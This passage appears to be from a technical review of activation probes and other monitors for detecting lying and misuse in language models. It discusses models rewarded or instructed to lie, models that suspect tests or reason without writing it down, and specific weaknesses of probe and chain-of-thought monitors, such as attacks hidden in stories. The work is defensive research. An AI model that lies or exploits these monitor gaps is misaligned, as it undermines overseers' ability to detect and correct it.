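so relying on a low-variance direction costs more. Their remedy is whitening, which rescales the activations before training so that all directions have equal variance and no correlation. It doesn't require anyone to know what the misleading signal is. In a simulation, they made a misleading signal five times as strong as the real one and let it agree with the label in 90% of training examples. Ordinary logistic regression relied heavily on the misleading signal. With whitening, accuracy was nearly perfect on test data where that signal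 was useless, as long as there were fewer noise coordinates than training examples.

Whitening works here because the two signals disagree in 10% of the examples. If they never disagreed, the data would give no reason to favour one over the other, and *a* would still be 1/26 in the example above.

### A model rewarded for lying

Jayabahu (2026) tested this problem in a simple game in *The Truth Was Never Gone*. The paper uses the term "perfect aliasing" for cases where two labels always agree. In the game, the system prompt gave the model the value of an access flag, either 0 or 1. A user then claimed to be an ally or a rival and asked for the value. Training rewarded the model for telling allies the truth and lying to rivals. The model had to reply with one of two letters, and the code linking letters to values changed each time, so a probe could not succeed by predicting the letter.

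Jayabahu trained one set of probes only on conversations with allies, and another on conversations with both allies and rivals. These are their AUROCs for the true value of the flag in new conversations with rivals, at the last layer:

| Model | Lies to rivals | Trained on allies only | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded for lying | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded for lying | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
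| Qwen2.5-14B, instructed to lie | 94% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, less successful training | 47% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, less successful training | 54% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

Another linear probe could read the flag perfectly from the same activations, as the last column shows, so the 0.006 does not mean that Gemma had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it. The first probe was still accurate, but for a different quantity. An AUROC of 0.006 for the true value is an AUROC of 0.994 for its opposite, which is the answer the game requires the model to give a rival.

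The last two models in the table gave rivals the same answer regardless of the flag's value, so they were wrong about half the time. Their probes did not invert, which the formula predicts if e is the answer the model actually gives. A constant e does not affect the ranking, leaving only a·t to determine it. Jayabahu does not settle whether the inverted probes follow the model's actual answer or the answer the game requires, since the two are the same when a model plays perfectly.

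Training on both kinds of conversation requires labelled lies, which an operator may not have for a model that nobody has caught lying. The mixed training sets were about twice as large, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from separating the two labels.

The perfect scores are also limited evidence, because the prompt states the flag's value and the probe may be reading a stored copy of it. In a harder version, the model had to work out the value by comparing the lengths of two queues. A probe trained on both allies and rivals did no better than chance through layer 16 of Gemma, then rose to 1.000. When the prompt stated the value, the probe could read it by layer 4. This suggests the probe in the harder version was reading something the model had computed. But none of the models lied reliably in that version, so it doesn't reproduce the main result.

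Researchers who train a new probe for each prompt or model they compare can also mistake differences between the probes for differences in the models. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 differently worded instructions about deceiving rivals. New probes trained on conversations with allies for each wording had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000, while a single probe trained on a reference wording stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. For one wording, the new probe scored 0.080 and the reference probe 0.986 on the same conversations, even though both had correctly classified every held-out conversation with an ally. Most of the spread came from the probes rather than the model. But a fixed probe isn't always better. One trained on the game with a stated flag fell to 0.282 in the queue version, where a newly trained probe reached 1.000. Jayabahu recommends reporting results from both fixed and newly trained probes.

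### Role-play, likelihood and obedience

True answers usually match the model's own answer, but they usually have other properties too. Chatbots learn to be honest, so a true answer is usually also the more likely one and the one that complies with the model's instructions. Von Klinski and colleagues stress-tested eight earlier probes to see what happens when these properties don't occur together.

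Researchers had three models with 27 to 70 billion parameters play 15 characters who deny established facts, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. Each character answered about 100 yes-or-no questions, and the same model answered them again as an ordinary assistant, which produced 8,916 responses in total. The researchers count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the ordinary assistant consistently says, whatever the character believes. They chose this definition because a false answer can harm a user regardless of why the model gave it.

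Most of the probes seemed to work at first. But every false answer followed a prompt such as "You are a staunch flat-earther" and every true answer followed the ordinary assistant prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. The researchers therefore placed both answers after the same character prompt. They also built three tests in which the false answer had a property that normally goes with truth:

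- **Likelihood.** The prompt shows earlier questions with wrong answers and a scoring rule that rewards them, which makes another wrong answer more likely.
- **Character's belief.** The prompt says that the character privately believes something false, such as 7 × 6 = 13, but doesn't tell the model to say so.
- **Compliance.** The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks the formatting rule and the false answer, "[11]", follows it.

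These are the AUROCs for a selection of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B:

| Probe's training data | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Likelihood | Character's belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest (Apollo probe) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Honest and deceptive role-play | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| "Did you lie?" questions (Did-You-Lie probe) | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
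| "Are you a helpful AI?" (Anthropic's defection probe) | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| True and false facts in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| New probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The two earlier probes that barely changed when the prompt was the same had training data that also paired true and false answers with the same kind of prompt, so they could not have learned to detect an instruction to lie. They still did badly on the compliance test, where a score of 0.032 means that the probe nearly always rated the obedient false answer as more truthful than the disobedient true one. Only one earlier probe scored above 0.5 on compliance, and it ranked answers backwards on two of the other four tests.

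The researchers added questions to the new probe's training data for which the system prompt demands a wrong answer. The true answer to these questions breaks the instruction, and the model assigns the false one more than 99% of the two answers' combined probability. The perfect scores on the last three tests are unsurprising, because the training data deliberately separated truth from likelihood and compliance. The score of 0.976 on the characters is more informative, because none of them appeared in the training data.

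Other confounders (properties that vary along with the concept) probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the Did-You-Lie probe passed all three confounder tests almost perfectly but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the same character prompt. Some low scores like this one also depend on how a lie is defined. A probe that tracked the character's beliefs would fail this test, but someone who wanted to know whether a flat-earther character was sincere might prefer it.

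Natarajan and colleagues found a similar failure in a probe trained on instructions to play an honest or a deceptive person. In one prompt, Gemma 2 9B had to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation, and a customer asked whether Boeing had known about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The model answered truthfully, but the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. The researchers suspect that the probe flags true answers as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. On the part of the MASK benchmark that covers well-known facts, the probe's AUROC was only 0.374.

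Across 2,000 probes, the wording of the training instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, far more than any other factor varied. The layer explained 2.7% and the choice of facts 2.5%. Training a probe on instructions about lying under pressure raised the MASK score to 0.697.

With this kind of training, the label records which instruction the model received, not whether it lied. If the two instructions are equally common, Jayabahu points out, the label matches the model's behaviour in a share of cases equal to

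½ × [(1 − lying rate when told to be honest) + lying rate when told to deceive]

If a model lies in 5% of its replies under one instruction and 90% under another, a probe that only identifies the instruction can classify 92.5% of replies correctly, given equal numbers of replies under each. Jayabahu tested such probes on replies that did not state any answer, and they could still tell the two instructions apart. A high score on this task therefore doesn't establish that a probe detects lies.

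### Deception data that look like a test

Researchers usually get examples of deception from artificial scenarios, while their honest examples often include ordinary chat. If a model represents the difference between a test and real use, a deception probe may learn that difference instead of deception.

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, looked for a representation in Llama-3.3-70B of whether the model is being tested. They computed a direction as the difference between the model's mean activations for opposite answers to short questions about whether it was in a test. On a separate set of prompts, this direction distinguished test from deployment with an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.517 for a random direction and 0.584 for prompt length.

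They then applied the probe to four datasets that researchers use to study deception. It classified these shares of the prompts as test-like:

| Dataset | Classified as a test |
|---|---|
| Concealing insider trading | 100% |
| Deliberate underperformance | 94% |
| Role-playing | 81% |
| AI Liar | 37% |

The AI Liar prompts are shorter and closer to real situations, which may explain the lower figure. Smith and colleagues found something similar when they asked models directly. All but one rated most parts of MASK as much less plausible than system prompts from real users.

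The earlier derivation shows how a deception probe can end up partly detecting whether a prompt looks like a test. Let D be 1 for a deceptive reply and 0 for an honest one, and let T be 1 for a prompt that looks like a test and 0 for one that doesn't. If all the lies come from artificial scenarios and all the honest replies from ordinary chat, then D = T throughout the data, and a score of a·D + (1 − a)·T separates the classes perfectly for any a. With a = 0.3 and a threshold of 0.5, an honest answer to a benchmark question scores 0.7, a false alarm, and a lie to a real customer scores 0.3, so the probe misses it. The missed lie is the worse error because the monitor's main purpose is to catch lies outside tests.

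Comparing honest and deceptive replies within one scenario reduces this risk but may not remove it. In the insider-trading and underperformance data, Nguyen and colleagues found that scripted conversations tended to look more test-like when the reply was deceptive than when it was honest. They consider this result preliminary. The result could mean that deceptive replies make a conversation seem more artificial, or that the probe for tests responds partly to deception.

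Models may also lie more when a prompt looks artificial. In *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (2025), researchers rewrote prompts to look more like real use. The more a rewrite moved a probe's score towards real use, the more often models such as Llama 3.3 70B and Claude 4.1 Opus switched from a deceptive answer to an honest one or a refusal. The rewrites may have changed other things too, and one smaller model didn't show this pattern. But if the effect is real, the prompts that produce lies would look more artificial than those that produce honest answers, even if researchers did no selection.

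The obvious remedy is to include honest replies to artificial prompts and lies in realistic ones. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tried the equivalent for probes that detect tests, which have a coincidence of their own. Benchmark questions are often multiple-choice, while real users write freely, so a probe may learn the layout. Devbunova trained one probe on Llama-3.1-8B in the usual way, on benchmark questions and user chats, and another on all four combinations of purpose and layout. The table gives the share of prompts that each classified as a test:

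| Prompts | Usual training | All four combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Test prompts in conversational form | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User chats | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User chats rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe had learned to detect almost nothing but layout. Rewriting the chats in a formal academic tone without changing their layout hardly affected it. The second probe looks much better, but its test prompts came from the same four sources as its training prompts. It may have learned to recognise those sources, especially since the conversational test prompts all came from a single collection of dialogues.

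### Controls that expose the faults

**Matched pairs** differ in the concept and as little else as possible. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a probe built from 16 pairs of prompts. The two prompts in each pair have the same task, style and length, but only one presents the task as a test. Such pairs rule out topic and length as explanations for a high score, but the probe may still depend on the particular words that distinguish the two prompts.

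Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, measured how much a probe's direction depends on the wording of its prompts. Noël wrote six ways to present a task as a test and six to present it as real use, then combined them into 36 contrasts around identical task text. Directions from the same contrast but different tasks were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Directions from different contrasts had an average similarity of only 0.37, an angle of about 68°. Depending on the contrast, larger Qwen models seemed either more or less aware of being tested, with correlations between size and score from −0.99 to +0.94. A study with one wording could therefore have reported either trend, so matched pairs need many wordings.

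The strictest matched comparison for lies keeps the text the same and changes only what the model believes. *Telling FIBS* comes close with two model organisms that deny having the same hidden goal, one lying and the other honest. With their reasoning removed, a probe distinguished the lie from the honest denial with an AUROC of 0.995. However, the two models were trained differently, so they may differ in more than this one belief.

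Shuffled labels show how high a score can be by chance. For a difference of means, a researcher can swap the positive and negative examples in randomly chosen pairs, compute a new direction and score it the same way. Noël did this for a published measure of test awareness, the largest distance between AUROC and 0.5 at any layer. Because this measure is taken over many layers and ignores the sign, even a meaningless direction has a good chance of scoring high. For Qwen2.5-7B, the published score was 0.190, while shuffled directions averaged 0.203 or 0.220, depending on the prompt format. Across four models and two formats, the shuffled scores were 70% to 116% of the published ones.

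Shuffling can't detect a confounder, though. It breaks the labels' link to obedience as well as to truth, so a probe that had learned obedience would easily beat the shuffled version. A classifier that sees only the words of the prompt is a useful additional check. On the test set where Nguyen and colleagues' probe scored 0.816, Noël's word-counting classifier reached 0.993, using words such as "choice" to identify tests and "write" to identify real use. The classifier was trained on labelled examples from that set, so the two scores aren't directly comparable, but its result makes a high score on this set weak evidence that a model knows it is being tested.

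**Held-out types of lie** test whether a probe has learned more than the patterns specific to one dataset. Natarajan and colleagues trained probes on 80% of each of ten deception datasets and tested them on the remaining 20%. The AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The standard probe, trained on instructions to be honest or deceptive, averaged only 0.689 on the same ten datasets. A high score on a random split of one dataset is therefore weak evidence that a probe will detect a new kind of lie. It is also weak evidence that the probe will detect other harms, since the directions for harmful requests and unsafe tool use are nearly perpendicular. Length matters too, because a probe trained on short texts can fail on long ones.

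For a test on a held-out type of lie to be convincing, researchers should also elicit those lies differently from the training lies. If both sets of lies follow an instruction to deceive, a probe that detects only the instruction will pass.

**Models that lie because training rewarded it** avoid this problem, because nothing in the prompt tells them to lie. Current probes do poorly on them, as the drop on Cooney's trained organisms suggested. Jayabahu cites a study by Taufeeque and colleagues in which reward training lowered a probe's average AUROC outside the training domain to 0.376, even though the training did not target the probe. Jayabahu doesn't claim that perfect aliasing caused that drop, but a score below 0.5 is a reason to check for aliasing before concluding that the model has hidden the truth. A probe may also stop working on a model that was trained or prompted to evade it.

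A comparison between a model rewarded for lying and one instructed to lie needs both models to lie equally consistently. With Llama-3.1-8B, Jayabahu's ally-trained probe scored 0.000 on the rewarded model and at least 0.985 on the instructed one, but the instructed model also lied less consistently, so reward training may not explain the gap. In pairs from other model families, where both models lied to every rival and told every ally the truth, the probe scored 0.000 on both.

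## Probes as live monitors

Most experiments described so far ran probes on finished texts, in datasets where harmful cases were common. A live monitor checks everything that passes through an AI service, nearly all of it harmless, and has to flag harmful cases early enough for the service to block a reply or stop an agent.

Monitoring all traffic is only practical if it takes little extra compute, and a probe reads activations that the model has already computed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) estimates the compute needed for a linear probe that reads every layer of Google's Gemma 3 27B. The paper assumes 46 layers with 4,096 coordinates each. The probe does one multiplication and one addition per coordinate, or 2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token. Even a small separate language model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per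 token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

### From token scores to one decision

A probe gives each token j a score sⱼ, and the monitor has to turn these scores into one number S, a step called pooling. These are the main options for a text of n tokens:

- **Mean:** S = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n
- **Attention:** S = Σⱼ aⱼsⱼ, where the weights aⱼ add up to 1 and are proportional to e^(q·hⱼ), as in the attention probe for high-stakes messages
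- **Maximum:** S = maxⱼ sⱼ
- **Maximum over windows:** S = maxₜ (sₜ₋ₖ₊₁ + … + sₜ) / k, the highest average over any k consecutive tokens

Suppose a harmful passage has 20 tokens that score +5 each, every other token scores −1, and the alarm goes off above 0. For attention pooling, let q·h be 6 for those 20 tokens and 0 for the rest, so each harmful token gets e⁶ ≈ 403 times the weight of a harmless one. The windows are 10 tokens long.

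| Pooling | Harmful passage in 100 tokens | Same passage in a million tokens | Harmless million tokens with one stray +5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.20 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Attention | 4.94 | −0.95 | −1.00 |
| Maximum | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Maximum over windows | 5 | 5 | −0.40 |

In the long text, the passage raises the mean by only 0.00012, so a lower threshold would hardly help. Attention makes the 20 harmful tokens count as much as about 8,000 harmless ones, which is plenty in a short message but very little among a million. Taking the maximum keeps the signal at any length, but a single stray token can trigger a false alarm, and a longer text is more likely to contain one. Averaging over short windows removes isolated spikes and keeps the signal from the passage.

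A monitor can update any of these scores as each token arrives. It stores a running sum and a count for the mean, and the numerator and denominator of the fraction for attention. Another option is an exponential moving average, Eₜ = αsₜ + (1 − α)Eₜ₋₁, for which it stores only one number. The monitor then uses the highest value E has reached.

### Gemini and the million-token prompt

Kramár and colleagues encountered the dilution problem when they built probes to catch requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of their probes only on short prompts. Training on long ones cost 22 times as much, because the activations for up to a million tokens did not fit in the memory of the training hardware.

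For the long test prompts, the researchers surrounded coding questions with code repositories. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the attacks, a harmful request came at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. The last column gives an error score for all the tests, long and short, which counts false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks:

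| Detector | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Linear probe, maximum of a moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.63% |
| MultiMax probe with 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.1% | 38.14% |
| Rolling attention probe (selected) | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |
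| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a text monitor | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

MultiMax, one of the new designs, transforms each token's activation with a small neural network, scores the result along several directions (one per "head"), and adds up each head's highest score. Those maxima can only rise as a text gets longer, and the researchers had set the thresholds on short texts, which probably explains why MultiMax flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. The rolling attention probe, which they selected for further tests, takes an attention-weighted average within each 10-token window and then the maximum over windows. It handled long prompts nearly as well as the attention probe trained on long prompts.

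The probe's design affected its error much more than its random starting point did. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe from 100 random starting points. Choosing the best start on validation data typically lowered the error by 0.3 percentage points, while replacing the linear mean probe with the best design lowered it by 3.9 points. They also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, to try about 2,500 designs. It produced versions of MultiMax on its own, and the final one had an overall error of 2.53%.

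Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro had lower overall error than every probe in Kramár and colleagues' results, although the paper says that one probe outperforms all the language models tested. The error bars are wide, so it would be fairer to say that the probe is about as good at a tiny fraction of the cost. The selected probe also had weaknesses unrelated to length. It missed 26% of attacks that built up over several turns and 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had hidden in a story, while Flash missed 14% and 21%. The researchers acknowledge that their techniques do little against attackers who adapt to the defence. They also tested only prompts, so the study doesn't show whether a probe could stop a harmful reply partway through.

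### Two-stage monitoring

An operator can combine the low cost of a probe with the accuracy of a language model by running the probe on everything and the language model only on some cases. If the probe costs c₁ per case, the language model costs c₂ and the probe passes on a share e of cases, the average cost is

c₁ + e·c₂

Since c₁ is close to zero, sending 8% of cases to the language model uses about 8% of the compute needed to run it on every case, if those cases are of average length.

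Google's system uses two thresholds. It treats a prompt as harmless if the probe's score is below the lower threshold and harmful if it is above the upper one, and sends everything in between to the language model. Kramár and colleagues found that passing about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. They also report a combination that beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. They chose the best operating points using the test data, so the results may look slightly better than they would on new traffic.

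The language model checks only what the probe flags, so it can't catch an attack that the probe doesn't flag. If the probe flags 95% of attacks and the language model catches 90% of those, the system catches 85.5%. The probe's threshold therefore has to be low, which is acceptable because a false alarm at this stage only uses some computing time.

The later stages can also be probes. Kramár and colleagues describe work by Oldfield and colleagues (2025) on a series of probes, called truncated polynomial classifiers, that correspond to the terms of a polynomial and need progressively more compute. The first-degree terms alone give an ordinary linear probe, and the second-degree terms add products of pairs of coordinates. The monitor can stop early when a case is clear and otherwise compute more terms.

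Products of pairs of activation coordinates let a probe detect combinations that no weighted sum of the coordinates can. In the example of foil or water placed in a microwave or on a laptop, let x be +1 for foil and −1 for water, and let y be +1 for the microwave and −1 for the laptop. The product xy is +1 for the dangerous combinations, foil in the microwave and water on the laptop, and −1 for the two safe ones. But an activation with 4,096 coordinates has about 8.4 million such products, so computing all of them would take far more computation than the linear terms.

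### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic uses Constitutional Classifiers to block jailbreaks that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It trains them on examples generated from a set of rules called a "constitution". The earlier version checked prompts and replies separately, so an attacker could get past it by eliciting a reply that looked harmless on its own. Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with an "exchange classifier", a language model that reads the reply together with the prompt. This was harder to get past but used 50% more compute, so they looked for ways to run it less often.

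In the final system, a linear probe reads the activations while Claude writes. If its score passes a threshold, a classifier built from the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The second stage still uses the probe's score because the probe and the classifier make different mistakes. Two detectors that each miss 10% of attacks will both miss 1% of attacks if their errors are independent, but 10% if their errors are identical. On a collection of jailbreak attempts, the scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier were less correlated than those of two language-model classifiers, and combining the probe with the Haiku classifier blocked more attacks than combining the two language-model classifiers.

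Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack each system. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions:

| System | Relative cost | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
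| Two language models in sequence | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about 40 times less computation than the exchange classifier, but it is not clearly more robust than the two language models in sequence. If it were just as vulnerable as they are, there would be about a 48% chance of finding no more than one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. The results do support the conclusion that replacing most of the computation with a linear probe did not make the system noticeably easier to break. In an estimated 1,736 hours of trying, nobody found a universal jailbreak that got the system to answer all eight questions in at least half the detail of an unprotected model.

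In a month-long trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to a second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. The second stage therefore cleared about 99% of the exchanges it checked. With attacks this rare, the probe would have been unusable if it had refused requests by itself at the same threshold.

### Training a probe to score unfinished text

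A probe used as a live monitor must score a reply before the model finishes writing it. The training data make this harder, because each exchange has one label for the whole text. Suppose two exchanges start with the same harmless paragraph and only one of them turns harmful. Ordinary training labels the paragraph harmful in one case and harmless in the other, so the probe learns to give it a 0.5 probability of being harmful.

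Cunningham and colleagues changed the loss to avoid this. They first average the scores over the last 16 tokens, so that one odd token can't trigger an alarm. They then weight the loss at each position t in proportion to

e^(s̄ₜ/τ)

where s̄ₜ is the averaged score and τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. With τ = 1, a position that scores +2 counts e⁴ ≈ 55 times as much as one that scores −2. In a harmful exchange, the probe can therefore score the harmless opening low at little cost, provided that it scores the harmful part high. In a harmless exchange, most of the loss falls on the positions with the highest scores, which are the ones most likely to cause a false alarm.

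The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers, using a threshold at which 0.1% of ordinary chats were refused. Averaging the scores and weighting the loss each reduced the share of attacks that succeeded, and using both worked best. Reading every layer further lowered the attack success rate to about 1.4%, close to that of the Haiku classifier. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifier did, which is another reason for a second stage.

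### Reflection AI's cyber probe

A probe that scores the whole conversation can't show an operator which step of an agent's work was harmful. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) try to locate the harm as well as detect it. Their Iris Cyber Probe reads one layer of Beam, a language model made by their company, Reflection AI.

The probe is a small recurrent network with about 350,000 parameters. It compresses each activation to 64 numbers and keeps a memory m of 128 numbers. Its memory unit, called a minGRU, updates each number in the memory as

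mₜ = (1 − gₜ)mₜ₋₁ + gₜcₜ

where the network computes the new content cₜ and the gate gₜ from the current token. If the gate had a constant value, this would be an exponential moving average. Because the gate varies, the probe can learn to let one token change the memory a lot and another hardly at all.

The training data contain over a million labelled chunks from 52,387 conversations, most of them records of agents using tools. A chunk is a single request, action or explanation. A language model divided the conversations into chunks and labelled each one by answering a series of questions about Reflection AI's policy on cyber misuse. When its answers left a chunk's label uncertain, the researchers excluded that chunk from both the training loss and the scoring.

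They compared the probe with Kimi K3 as a text monitor. For both, they set thresholds meant to flag at most 5% of harmless agent sessions in the validation data, and then measured performance on new sessions:

| | Iris Cyber Probe | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks detected | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmless chunks flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Harmful sessions detected | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless sessions flagged | 5.4% | 5.9% |

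The 20-percentage-point gap in the first row shrinks to 1.5 points when the task is to detect whether a session contains anything harmful. The probe's main advantage is that it finds more of the harmful steps, but it also flags more harmless ones. At a stricter threshold of 1%, however, the probe detected 80% of harmful sessions, compared with 65% for Kimi K3.

The labels give the probe an advantage over Kimi K3 because the same process produced its training labels and the test labels. The probe could learn how that process decides borderline cases, whereas Kimi K3 had only a prompt and one call per chunk. Some labels may also be wrong. The probe flagged 21% of the chunks labelled harmless in harmful sessions, but only 0.8% of chunks in sessions with no harm. When the researchers read the flagged chunks from harmful sessions, many appeared to be harmful.

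Among 2,828 harmful sessions, the first alarm came before or during the first harmful chunk in 66% and after it in 28%. The other 6% had no alarm. An alarm during the chunk may still be too late to stop a command, because one chunk can contain both the agent's reasoning and the tool call.

The probe had mixed results on tests from outside its training data. When Alfano and colleagues replayed attacks that had succeeded against Beam, the estimated success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. The attacker had received no feedback from the probe, so this doesn't show how well the probe resists deliberate evasion. On single cybersecurity questions, Kimi K3 and two other text monitors separated harmful from harmless requests better than the probe at low false-positive rates. On 3,217 harmless coding sessions, the probe flagged 0.56% and the text monitors at most 0.09%, although the text monitors scored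 whole sessions instead of every token.

The probe also added more overhead than its number of operations would suggest. With 64 simultaneous users, output fell by only 0.6% when the probe ran on a fifth graphics processor alongside the four that served Beam, but output per processor fell by about 20%. When the probe shared one of the four processors, total output fell by 4.8%, and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Part of the delay comes from holding each token until the probe has scored it.

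### Are linear probes out of date?

Google, Anthropic and Reflection AI each tested their own system on their own data, with their own thresholds and definitions of harm. The share of attacks that got past Anthropic's probe (1.4%) therefore can't be compared with the share of chunks that Reflection AI's probe caught (93.1%).

The best probes in the Google and Reflection AI studies are not linear. According to Alfano and colleagues, OpenAI's probe also applies a small neural network to each token and then uses attention. But the probe in Anthropic's final system is linear and reads all layers. The linear probes in Google's comparison read only one layer, and Reflection AI's comparison includes no linear probe. Nobody has yet compared a well-trained linear probe that reads all layers with the newer designs on the same traffic.

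Reflection AI measured how much the memory adds by comparing the Iris probe with a small neural network that scores each token separately. It scored both by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) at false-positive rates up to 10%, rescaled so that guessing gives 0.5. The Iris probe scored 0.884 on chunks, compared with 0.835 for the memoryless network, but the gap was smaller on whole sessions (0.950 compared with 0.939). The two were about equal when trained on 10,000 chunks, so memory seems to help mainly when there is a lot of training data and the operator needs to know where the harm is. In FAR.AI's deception tests, too, linear probes did about as well as larger probes on most models, but not on Kimi K3.

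### Reading the model's reasoning instead

A text monitor can look for signs of a harmful plan in a model's chain of thought. Unlike a probe, it needs no labelled examples or access to activations, and when it raises an alarm, a reviewer can read the passage that caused it. In Cooney's study of models trained to lie, a text monitor that read the reasoning did better than any probe, though the study included only lies that the reasoning revealed.

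A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning fails when the model reasons without writing it down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) gives this as one of the reasons Anthropic's interpretability team changed its priorities. It reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. OpenAI has also found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's team now puts more weight on monitors that inspect activations and on other work that could help with safety within about 18 months.

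Because a model can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning, the absence of suspicious reasoning is weaker evidence of safety than it used to be. This ability doesn't mean that a model will hide a harmful plan. Training can weaken the evidence further, as Alfano and colleagues note that the signal in written reasoning can degrade when developers optimise a model against a monitor that reads that reasoning.

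The model can also act as its own monitor. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic that follows each of Claude's replies with a short instruction to assess the conversation. The output records whether the request may be harmful, the kind of harm, whether Claude refused and how urgently a person should review it, with a one-sentence explanation. This takes fairly little extra compute because the server has already stored the intermediate results of processing the conversation, so it only has to process the instruction and generate a few tokens.

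At a 1% false-positive rate, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with that classifier, so its errors count as correct answers. Zhang and colleagues also report that self-assessment has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods missed. Unlike an ordinary probe, it gives reviewers a priority score and an explanation. However, the assessment comes after the reply, and it depends on the model reporting honestly, which is reasonable to assume when checking for misuse by the user but not when the model itself is under suspicion.

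### Translating activations into text

Probes and self-assessment both require someone to choose a question in advance. A natural language autoencoder instead describes an activation in ordinary words, without labelled examples of any concept. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained several for Claude models at Anthropic.

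The method uses two modified copies of the model under study:

1. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives a prompt in which an activation h takes the place of one token, and writes a short description z.
2. The second copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces a vector ĥ.
3. Training adjusts both copies to make the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖² as small as possible.

A sparse autoencoder also reconstructs the activation, but from a list of active features instead of a written description. If the written description leaves out something important, the reconstructor can't recover it, so training rewards informative descriptions. The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of the average reconstruction error to the error from always guessing the average activation. For example, if these errors are 0.15 and 0.50, the fraction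 is 0.70.

This loss doesn't require the description to be true or even readable, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. To discourage this, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries of the text that led to each activation, after which the fraction of variation explained was 0.3 to 0.4. They then penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far in writing style during the main training, which raised the fraction to between 0.6 and 0.8. The remaining 20–40% of the variation could include signs of a rare but dangerous plan.

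These descriptions can point to a belief that nobody would have trained a probe to detect in advance. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. In a separate test, AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model found the cause of its behaviour more often when they could use the descriptions.

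The descriptions also indicated that Claude sometimes suspected it was being tested but didn't write this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues can't check this directly because they have no independent record of what the model believed. Their indirect evidence is that such descriptions appeared more often for test conversations than for real traffic, and less often after they rewrote the tests to look more realistic. These results would fit a model that suspects a test, but also a verbalizer that responds to artificial-looking text. Probes for test awareness have the same ambiguity.

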